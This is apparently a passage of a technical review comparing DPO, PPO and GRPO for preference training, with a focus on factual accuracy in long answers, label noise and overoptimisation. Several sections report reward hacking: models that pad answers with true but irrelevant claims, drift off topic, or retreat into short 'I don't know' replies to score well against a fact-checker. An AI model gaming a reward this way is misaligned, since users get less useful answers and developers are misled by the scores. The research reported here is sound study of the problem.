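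Training length may explain part of the disagreement. The calculation with a gap of 1.21 assumes the model learns one preference from many similar pairs. If it trains long enough to memorise each pair separately, it will learn the wrong labels as well as the right ones. In the ROPO experiments, DPO on data with added label flips generally did worse in its second and third passes than in its first. The F-DPO experiments used three passes, which may have added to the harm from the original labels.

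Newer methods try to identify individual bad labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists one method that treats wrong labels as rare outliers and another that looks for them using how predictable each answer is to the model. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that most noise-robust methods neglect pairs that have no right order. Two equally true answers are such a pair, so swapping their labels wouldn't correct anything.

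Tests with biased errors are less common. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes one in which the researchers flipped labels to favour shorter answers. Their method ranked test pairs more accurately than the noise-robust methods they compared it with, but they measured agreement with preferences, not factual accuracy.

### Is DPO more fragile than RLHF?

The F-DPO experiments have no RLHF baseline, so they don't show whether PPO would have performed better with the original labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on the same wrong labels, but in a sentiment task. They trained GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward to build 10,000 training pairs with a clear correct order, then reversed the order in 40% of them at random.

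| Method | Mean reward, clean labels | Mean reward, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| cDPO | – | 0.83 |
| PPO with the conservative loss | – | 0.87 |
| rDPO | – | 0.99 |
| PPO with the robust loss | – | 0.94 |

PPO's scores fell more than DPO's. The spread of the scores implies that almost every review scored close to 0 or 1, so about 12% of DPO's reviews and 22% of PPO's were negative. Applying either the conservative or the robust loss to PPO's reward model helped.

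This is only weak evidence that DPO is the more robust method. DPO's mean reward was 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 1,000. DPO would have looked worse than PPO if the researchers had stopped at 400 steps. The model also only had to learn a positive tone, which appears in almost every pair. Facts about different people and places have much less in common, so a model has fewer correct labels to offset a wrong one.

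PPO may also lead a model to make false claims that a flawed reward model overrates, while DPO can lead it to memorise mislabelled pairs. These tendencies don't show which method loses more accuracy when both use labels from the same mistaken raters.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that, in general, DPO's error grows in proportion to the mismatch between real preferences and the Bradley-Terry model, while RLHF's grows only with the square of the mismatch. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true rewards closely enough for this result, but training on distorted labels won't necessarily find them. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss would learn the same distorted gap as DPO.

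## DPO and PPO trained on the same preference pairs

Testing whether DPO or PPO makes better use of preference labels requires training both on the same pairs, starting from the same model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues did this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), starting from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 with SFT but no preference training. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO directly on the pairs. They trained another with PPO, using the same prompts and a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

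Four of the datasets contained 60,908 pairs each, and the fifth, from Chatbot Arena, contained 20,465. The average score covers 11 benchmarks in six categories, including coding and safety. "Factuality" is accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU. "Truthfulness" is the share of TruthfulQA questions that the model answers truthfully and informatively in its own words, according to two classifiers.

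| Preference pairs | Average: DPO / PPO | Truthfulness: DPO / PPO | Factuality: DPO / PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question site) | 56.7 / 57.3 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 55.3 / 55.1 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' choices) | 54.7 / 55.9 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 55.4 / 55.2 |
| HH-RLHF (paid annotators) | 57.8 / 57.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 55.2 / 54.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 / 58.7 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 55.6 / 55.2 |
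| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 / 62.2 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 55.3 / 56.0 |

Before this training, the model had an average of 56.8, with 56.6 for truthfulness and 55.4 for factuality.

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall, mostly because of coding, safety and reasoning. Its factuality was 0.1 points lower. Neither algorithm has a clear lead on truthfulness. PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO, but the difference shrinks to 1.1 points without the Nectar dataset, and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so a difference of two points could easily be chance. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback experiment on Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 71.4 for truthfulness, while PPO scored 69.6 with an 8B reward model and 72.8 with a 70B one.

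Ivison and colleagues trained both methods on the same pairs but tuned them separately, settling on three passes and a β of 0.01 for DPO, and one pass and a β of 0.05 for PPO. This compares the methods fairly as developers would use them, but it doesn't test the theory that they share an optimum at the same β. PPO took about three days, plus ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

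### Better pairs mattered more than the algorithm

Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO on 14 datasets at up to 500,000 pairs each. The average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 and truthfulness from 54.7 to 69.3, so the choice of data made far more difference than the choice of algorithm. Factuality stayed within a point of 55 throughout, so preference training evidently taught the model few new facts.

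For three datasets, they ran DPO at two sizes:

| Preference pairs | Truthfulness with 60,908 pairs | Truthfulness with more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.2 | 67.4 (500,000) |
| HH-RLHF | 60.0 | 65.6 (158,530) |
| Nectar | 68.1 | 68.2 (180,099) |

Training on 60,908 StackExchange pairs brought no improvement over SFT, but training on eight times as many brought results close to those from UltraFeedback. Tripling the Nectar data made almost no difference. The researchers made three passes over each dataset, so the larger sets also meant more training steps, and some of the gain may come from longer training.

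Very small sets gave mixed results. Training on 811 UltraFeedback pairs with TruthfulQA's own questions as prompts left truthfulness at 55.7, slightly below the SFT model. Training on 2,339 pairs about questions with false premises raised it to 60.8.

Training the reward model on more data made it better at ranking answers but didn't improve PPO's results either. Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture of about 260,000 preference pairs, more than four times as many as in UltraFeedback. It scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank existing answers, compared with 61.0 for the one trained on UltraFeedback. But the language model they trained against it with PPO averaged 61.6, compared with 62.2 with the UltraFeedback reward model.

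### Why MMLU and TruthfulQA are weak tests of long answers

On MMLU, the model only picks one of four options. The accuracy of a biography depends on how many claims the model makes and whether it leaves out details it has low confidence in, such as a date. In the FLAME experiments, training considerably changed the number of false claims per biography but hardly changed MMLU accuracy.

TruthfulQA requires the model to write, but its questions are about common misconceptions and can usually be answered in a sentence. A model can learn to reject popular myths and still invent details about an obscure musician's career. For example, the 13B version of Llama-2-Chat scored 88.0 for truthfulness in Ivison and colleagues' tests, far above any of their own models, but the 70B version had the lowest factual precision of all the models in the FLAME table. The two versions differ in size, but the contrast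 is large enough to make TruthfulQA a poor guide to accuracy in long answers.

The tests on Tülu 2 therefore don't show which algorithm produces fewer false claims in long answers. Experiments that use a fact-checker for both DPO and online training measure this more directly.

### How DPO can favour an answer that no pair contains

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO has a flaw that PPO avoids. Their example has three possible answers, here labelled "Paris", "Beijing" and "Atlantis". The reference model gives "Paris" and "Beijing" a probability of 0.5 each and "Atlantis" a probability of 0. The only training pair has "Paris" as the preferred answer and "Beijing" as the rejected one.

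Call the trained model's probabilities of "Paris" and "Beijing" a and b. The two reference probabilities are equal and cancel out, so the DPO loss becomes

L = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The loss depends only on the ratio of b to a, so it approaches zero as b does, whether a is 1 or 0.1. If a is 0.1, the remaining 0.9 of the probability must go to "Atlantis", the only answer left.

| Model | Paris | Beijing | Atlantis |
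|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PPO can't reach the DPO solution in the table, because its penalty covers every answer the model might write and is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues prove that every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss, but that some DPO solutions are not PPO solutions.

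The example relies on the reference model giving "Atlantis" a probability of exactly zero, which language models rarely do for any text. If that probability were 0.001, a reward model fitted to the single pair could give "Atlantis" any score without contradicting a label, and PPO would favour it too if the score were high enough. A practical comparison would therefore measure how often each method makes this mistake.

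Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers, and left many answers out of the preference pairs. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some of the missing answers. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO kept such answers at low probabilities despite the reward model's errors. The researchers attribute this to PPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model.

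When labellers disagree about which of two valid answers is better, the DPO loss can also fail to limit the probability of a false third answer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, consider two answers that each win once against the other. Suppose they are "Paris" and "Paris, France", and the reference model assigns them equal probability. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also assigns them equal probability, whether that is 0.5 each or 0.01 each with 0.98 for "Beijing".

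By contrast, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of an answer missing from the data. This can't be exactly true of a real model, because probabilities add up to one. If "Paris" rises from 0.30 to 0.35 while "Beijing" falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the total probability of the other answers must rise from 0.10 to 0.25. But the paper's practical conclusion is sound. If no pair contains the true answer, nothing in the DPO loss directs the model towards it.

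### PPO's lead in safety, dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on real data, starting with SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgements about which answers are safe and helpful. They trained Llama-2-7B and measured how many of its answers were safe, using the dataset's official scoring model.

| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| PPO | 99.5% |
| DPO | 55.4% |
| DPO after SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% |
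| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% |
| DPO with fresh answers, four rounds | 99.9% |

DPO did badly when the stored answers were unlike the model's own. SFT on answers similar to the stored ones helped. Iterative DPO, which generates new answers from the SFT model and labels them with a reward model, also helped. It matched PPO on safety, but its answers were less helpful.

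In the filtering experiments, removing pairs of two unsafe answers improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing pairs of two safe answers made the model safer still but much less helpful, because those pairs had shown which of two acceptable answers was more useful. Pairs of two false or two true answers are roughly similar, but the results may not carry over well to factual accuracy, because removing pairs of two false answers had mixed results in the F-DPO experiments.

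PPO and DPO learned from the same human preferences in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with ties in the rest. It also preferred PPO to iterative DPO, 36% to 28%. GPT-4 was judging overall quality, not factual accuracy alone.

The most striking result comes from programming contests, where PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2% and DPO none. However, this comparison doesn't hold the labels fixed, because PPO trained online, with a reward for each new program that passed the tests, while DPO trained offline on stored pairs of correct and incorrect programs.

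PPO also needed careful tuning. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the SFT model solved 38.6% of the easiest ones and the first version of PPO solved only 18.0%. After the researchers normalised the training signal, enlarged the batches and let the reference model change slowly, PPO solved 44.4%. Iterative DPO solved 34.2%, so without these changes the comparison would have favoured DPO.

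### Does the chosen answer matter more than the rejected one?

A developer with a limited budget might spend it on better chosen answers or on more revealing rejected ones. Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8B Llama 3.1 model with SFT but no preference training. A reward model sorted five answers to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. The researchers then varied one side of the pairs while holding the other fixed, and averaged three runs. These are the TruthfulQA scores for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 46.8 before DPO:

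| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 56.1 |
| Medium | Worst | 58.0 |
| High | Worst | 61.3 |
| Best | Worst | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 58.7 |

Improving the chosen answer raised the TruthfulQA score steadily, by six points in all. The choice of rejected answer mattered less, though using the worst one still scored about three points higher than using any other. With Open Assistant, a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts, every combination scored between 47.1 and 49.1, with no clear pattern. Pan and colleagues call the benefit of improving the chosen answer universal, but for TruthfulQA it appears only with the larger dataset.

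They explain the asymmetry with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. If π_w(y|x) is how often an answer appears among the chosen ones and π_l(y|x) how often it appears among the rejected ones, then

π_DPO(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

If "Paris" makes up 60% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, the ratio is 3, and at β = 0.5 its weight is multiplied by 3², or nine. An answer that labellers almost never choose has a ratio near zero whether it makes up 10% or 30% of the rejected answers, so changing the mix of bad answers has little effect. The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently, which is only an approximation when one labeller compares them side by side.

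Ivison and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They built three sets of 10,000 pairs from the answers of strong, middling and weak models. DPO on these sets gave truthfulness scores of 58.9, 60.6 and 60.5, so better answers did not improve truthfulness. But in the strong set the rejected answers also came from strong models, so the two answers in each pair may have differed less clearly. Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected answers separately, so their test is the better evidence on this question.

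Neither experiment used factual accuracy as its measure of quality. The answer a reward model scores highest may be detailed and well organised but contain facts the model being trained hasn't learned. Training on such facts is the suspected cause of the drop in accuracy in the FLAME pilot.

### Mixing in the model's own answers

Pan and colleagues also replaced some of the stored data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model being trained. With high-quality chosen answers, replacing 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% gave a win rate of 39.2% and a TruthfulQA score of 56.4. With low-quality chosen answers, the win rate rose by about two points and the TruthfulQA score didn't change.

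A developer who looked only at win rates would have considered the mixture a clear success and missed the small loss on TruthfulQA, which Pan and colleagues don't explain. Training the model to prefer outside answers to its own may teach it to imitate claims it can't support.

In a related experiment, the chosen answers stayed fixed while new rejected answers were generated as the model changed. A mathematical derivation shows that with a small β, this is close to SFT on the chosen answers with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The TruthfulQA scores after training on UltraFeedback were also close, at 58.0 with this kind of DPO and 57.1 with SFT. Sampling rejected answers online therefore offers little protection against unfamiliar facts if the chosen answers still come from a source other than the model.

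### When a reward model needs fewer pairs

RLHF can need less labelled data than DPO if the rule behind the labels is simple. If labellers always prefer the answer that cites a source, the reward model only has to detect the citation, which it might learn from a few hundred pairs. PPO can then use any number of unlabelled prompts to train the language model to cite sources. DPO has to learn from the labelled pairs alone how to change the probabilities of whole answers.

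*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives this idea a mathematical basis. It builds on an earlier proof that RLHF and DPO perform equally well when the possible reward models correspond exactly to the possible language models. It constructs cases in which the true reward is simpler than the best language model, so RLHF, which fits the reward first, needs fewer samples than DPO.

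Factual accuracy may not be such a case. "Prefer the true birthplace" is a short rule, but a reward model can't apply it without encoding everyone's birthplace. A few thousand pairs can't supply that information, but they might train the model to penalise exact dates in biographies of obscure people, which would reduce false claims even if it encoded none of the dates. PPO's advantage in data is therefore more plausible for caution than for individual facts, though none of these experiments tests this.

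### How long to train

Preference training improves a model up to a point and can then make it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for PPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6B reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained a 1.2B language model against each one. The smaller reward models' scores kept rising during training, while the 6B model's scores rose and then fell.

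Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the model it started from. The true score followed the curve

R(d) = d · (A − B · log d)

where A and B are constants fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is A − B − B·log d, which reaches zero when

log d = A/B − 1

With A = 1 and B = 0.5, for example, quality peaks at d = 2.7, a divergence of 7.4. At d = 7.4, a divergence of about 55, the model is no better than before training. Larger reward models had a smaller B and about the same A, so quality peaked higher and at a larger divergence.

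Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, it had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier. The model didn't reach a higher true quality score at the same KL distance from its starting point, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going over the same comparisons four times instead of once did not help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. The smaller sets of accuracy pairs in earlier experiments, such as FLAME's 3,315, are not far above 2,000. However, this threshold may not apply to DPO on accuracy pairs, because DPO has no separate reward model and the true judge in this experiment scored general quality.

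DPO follows a similar curve. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When β was low, most runs peaked after a quarter of the first pass, about 23,000 pairs, and further training made them worse. The 1B model declined soonest. Each win rate is based on 256 prompts, so the exact peaks are uncertain, but the pattern also appeared with Gemma 2 2B on a different dataset.

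Neither the DPO loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs was closely related to the win rate, so a developer can't tell from the loss when to stop training. The model has to write answers at several points during training, and someone has to check them.

The best point to stop training also depends on the measure. In a long PPO run by Ivison and colleagues, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose through all three passes. Accuracy on mathematics peaked after one pass and instruction-following after half a pass, while MMLU scores hardly changed. These results don't show when the factual precision of long answers would peak.

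More recent work combines the amount of data and the distance from the reference model in one formula. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as

√min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. When data is the limit, going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons improves performance by about 13%. When the divergence is the limit, more comparisons don't help. The experiments used a 70B reward model as the true judge and smaller ones of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They optimised answers by choosing the best of several or by reweighting the model's probabilities, so they don't test DPO directly.

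Over-optimisation is still a recognised problem of DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes training several models on separate parts of the data and favouring answers on which they agree, so that an answer one model overrates by accident gets less weight. The proof covers only the simplified case of a table of answers with no shared parameters.

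### Pairs with only one label, and how IPO limits them

Most datasets contain each pair only once. If 70% of labellers would choose "Paris", the dataset still records a single choice, which looks like a 100% preference. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that such a preference implies an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model.

The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. β changes how far the probabilities must move to produce a given gap, but no value of β limits the gap itself. In practice the gap stops growing because training ends or the updates become tiny.

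Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to solve this. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the idea. IPO maximises the probability that labellers prefer the model's answer, which can't exceed 1, instead of a reward with no upper limit. With m again standing for the difference between the two log-ratios, the loss for one pair is

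L = ( m − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.5 the target for m is 1. If "Beijing" starts out twice as likely as "Paris", training stops when "Paris" is 1.36 times as likely as "Beijing", and going further raises the loss. Azar and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO could overfit on that problem and IPO avoided it. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments IPO also stayed closer to the reference model, and the 6.9B model showed little or no decline.

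IPO gives every preference pair the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this pushes nearly equal answers too far apart and clearly different answers not far enough. For example, two biographies that differ in one minor date get the same target as a true biography paired with an invented one.

The target can also be too low to correct a confident error. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss while the model still ranks a pair in the wrong order. If the reference model gives "Beijing" ten times the probability of "Paris", IPO at β = 0.5 reaches its target when "Beijing" is still 3.7 times as likely as "Paris". Lowering β to 0.1 raises the target to 5, which is enough to put "Paris" first, but it also lets every other pair move further from the reference model.

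IPO doesn't solve the problem of missing answers either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference model. "Paris" and "Beijing" can both become rare while keeping the right ratio, and the probability they lose can go to "Atlantis".

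## DPO against online reinforcement learning with the same fact-checker

Two research teams have compared how well DPO and online reinforcement learning improve the accuracy of long answers. Each team used an automatic fact-checker to build preference pairs for DPO and to reward new answers during online training. Neither used human raters, so these aren't tests of RLHF in the strict sense. The first team found that the two methods improved accuracy equally but that DPO made the answers less helpful. The second found that online training improved accuracy far more but could also reduce helpfulness more.

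### How GRPO compares a group of answers

Both teams used GRPO for the online training. PPO usually needs a second network, about as large as the language model, to estimate the expected reward for a prompt. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate.

Suppose the model writes four biographies of Yo-Yo Ma, and the fact-checker gives them rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each biography's advantage is its reward minus the average of the four, 0.6.

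| Biography | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

GRPO makes biographies A and B more probable and C and D less probable. It limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

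Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so if A contains a false birth year, the update makes that year more probable along with A's true claims. Over many groups, though, biographies with the false year should score lower on average than similar ones without it, so training should make the error rarer.

The original GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.22 here. Rewards of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 would produce the same last column. The division therefore removes information about how large the gaps are, much as a preference pair does. The first team left out this step and the second kept it.

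### Equal precision but different win rates

The first comparison appears in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which a team at Meta published in August 2025 and revised in July 2026. The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had a larger model generate about 7,000 factual questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. For SFT, Llama answered 3,000 of these questions ten times each, writing out its reasoning before each answer. It was then trained to imitate the answer to each question with the highest VeriScore precision.

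DPO and GRPO both started from this SFT model and used the other 4,000 questions. For DPO, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and paired the two with the largest gap in precision, if the gap exceeded 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than 10%. This left 3,700 pairs. The more accurate answers tended to be shorter, so without the length limit a DPO model could learn to write much less.

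The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the original Llama model's.

| Model | Factual precision | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The two methods raised precision equally well, and each led on three of the six sets. But when GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, it chose the GRPO model's slightly more than half the time and the DPO model's only 37.8% of the time.

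GRPO's reward had a component that the DPO pairs lacked. If F is the number of supported claims in an answer and T the number of all its claims, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards detail. In the third, B is 1 if the original Llama model rates the answer above one it has just generated, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. For the model in the table, the researchers set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, so the reward included relevance but had no separate term for detail.

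The added 1 also puts very short answers at a disadvantage. An answer with a single true claim and nothing else scores 1/2, while one with 20 true claims and no false ones scores 20/21, or about 0.95. This may help explain why the GRPO model didn't shrink its answers to a few safe facts.

### Where the 16.6-point gap came from

The researchers repeated the GRPO run with different parts of the reward:

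| Reward | Factual precision | Correct / false claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

GRPO with only the precision reward is the closest match to DPO, whose pairs also depended on precision. Its win rate was 43.5%, 5.7 points above DPO's. Adding the relevance reward raised it by another 10.9 points, about two thirds of the total gap between GRPO and DPO.

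Even the 5.7 points may not all come from online training. The DPO pairs appear to be answers from the original Llama model, so they may not have covered the errors of the SFT model that DPO trained on them. DPO also used only two of the ten answers to each question, while GRPO learned from every answer it sampled.

Researchers can also consider helpfulness when they build DPO pairs, as in the FLAME experiments, where the win rate held up. The Meta team didn't try anything similar, so its experiment doesn't show that DPO has to make answers less helpful.

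Without the relevance reward, the model could score well by changing the subject. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one early version said that he was an immigration lawyer and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the small detail reward to the precision reward made this problem worse. The resulting model had the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate, so a developer who looked only at the fact-checker's figures would have picked the least helpful model.

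A large detail reward also encourages the model to include more doubtful claims. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more claim raises the precision term by 0.006 if it is supported and lowers it by 0.017 if it isn't, so adding the claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 73% likely to be right. With λ = 0.1, a supported claim adds another 0.003, which lowers that threshold to 65%. In the experiment, false claims rose from 12.8 to 17.0 per answer when the researchers raised λ from 0.01 to 0.1.

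The GRPO model became more cautious about details. The original model's description of Bellevue Hospital in New York included an invented founder, a figure for annual emergency visits and the claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The GRPO model left all of these out but kept the claim that the emergency department is one of the city's busiest.

### Fewer fact-checks but more hardware

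GRPO reached the same precision as DPO with fewer fact-checks. It made one pass over about 3,900 questions with four answers each, or about 16,000 checked answers. DPO used ten answers per question, or about 39,000 checked answers, but trained on only about 7,400 of them. The rest were checked only to find the best pair.

But GRPO needs the fact-checker's scores during training. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so checking 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 days. The researchers ran the steps of many checks in parallel, which cut the average to less than five seconds per answer and the total to less than a day.

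The DPO run used 16 H100 graphics processors. GRPO used 32 for training, 8 for writing answers and another 32 for the fact-checker. The researchers don't report how long the runs took, so the total computing time can't be compared. DPO needs a fact-checker too, but the fact-checker can label all the data before training begins, and later runs with other settings can reuse the labels.

To avoid testing with the same model used in training, the team checked claims with Llama-3.3-70B during training and with VeriScore's own smaller models during testing. However, both checks used the same method and Google Search, and no people checked the results.

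### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) compared DPO with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, a model already trained extensively in reasoning and conversation. The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, took its prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

For DPO, the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and paired the two with the largest gap in VeriScore precision, again keeping the lengths within 10% of each other. One GRPO run used the same VeriScore precision as its reward. Another used the researchers' own reward, which is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. A third rewarded an answer's general quality, as rated by a language model.

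| Training of Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate: biographies | Hallucination rate: average of two tests | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| SFT on the most accurate answers | 75.3% | 60.9% | 55.7% |
| DPO, VeriScore pairs | 66.9% | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 45.8% | 37.5% | 53.9% |
| GRPO, general quality reward | 80.4% | 65.4% | 55.0% |

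DPO and GRPO with the VeriScore reward used the same fact-checker, but GRPO reduced the hallucination rate by 21.3 points and DPO by 8.5. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's fixed data. Even the preferred answers contained errors, and the pairs stayed the same while the model changed.

The amount of checking may also have contributed. GRPO processed 16 prompts per step with eight answers each, so 1,000 steps with the VeriScore reward used 128,000 checked answers. The all-or-nothing run used 256,000 over 2,000 steps. If that run made the maximum of four passes over the data, the dataset had about 8,000 prompts, and DPO would have needed about 64,000 checks at eight answers per prompt. Online training probably used two to four times as many checks as DPO, whereas in the Meta experiment it used fewer than half as many.

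The general quality reward made the model less accurate. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the quality rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. This reward is more like the one used in ordinary RLHF than a fact-checker's score is, though here a machine supplied the ratings.

### How models exploit the two rewards

The VeriScore reward gives partial credit, so a model can raise its score by adding claims that are true but useless. Chen and colleagues found that their model wrote vague, high-level descriptions and correct statements unrelated to the question. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 54.7% to 42.2%.

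With the all-or-nothing reward, adding a true claim earns nothing. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing independently of the others, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with 20 claims 36% of the time. The surest way to earn the reward is to write very little or to reply "I don't know". Only the penalty for moving away from the reference model discourages this. When the researchers set β to 0.001 in one test, the model wrote short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. With β at 0.003 it kept its detail. (They used 0.001 for the 8B model in the table and 0.003 for a 4B version, so this test was probably on the smaller one.)

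The factor exp(r/β) in the formula for the optimal model may explain why the all-or-nothing reward did less harm. All passing answers get the same reward, so if a useful one was more likely than an odd one before training, it stays more likely. With a VeriScore reward and β at 0.001, an answer with a precision of 0.95 gains a factor of e⁵⁰ over one with 0.90, so the reference model's preference for useful answers hardly matters. Real training stops far short of this optimum, and dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale of the rewards, but training still pushes the model towards the highest score from the start.

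A model could also exploit the all-or-nothing reward by inventing details that the retrieved pages neither confirm nor contradict. This doesn't seem to have been the main effect, because the test counted every unsupported claim as false and the hallucination rate still fell sharply. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, with about 16 fewer false claims and almost no change in the number of correct ones (8.8 to 8.6).

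Chen and colleagues tried three other versions of the reward. One gave a reward of 1 for a VeriScore precision of at least 0.5, one gave the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, and one had the checker rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. All three made the model less useful, so the good result seems to depend on both judging the answer as a whole and allowing no partial credit.

### Why the two experiments disagree

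The papers seem to disagree about how much DPO helps, since precision rose by 22.8 points in the Meta experiment and by 8.5 in the other. But SFT produced 10.9 of the 22.8 points before DPO began. Chen and colleagues applied DPO directly to Qwen3-8B. Counting only the gain from the final method gives a different picture:

| Gain in factual precision, in points | Llama: all tests | Llama: biographies | Qwen3-8B: all tests | Qwen3-8B: biographies |
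|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.9 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 12.2 | 10.6 | 21.3 | 24.5 |

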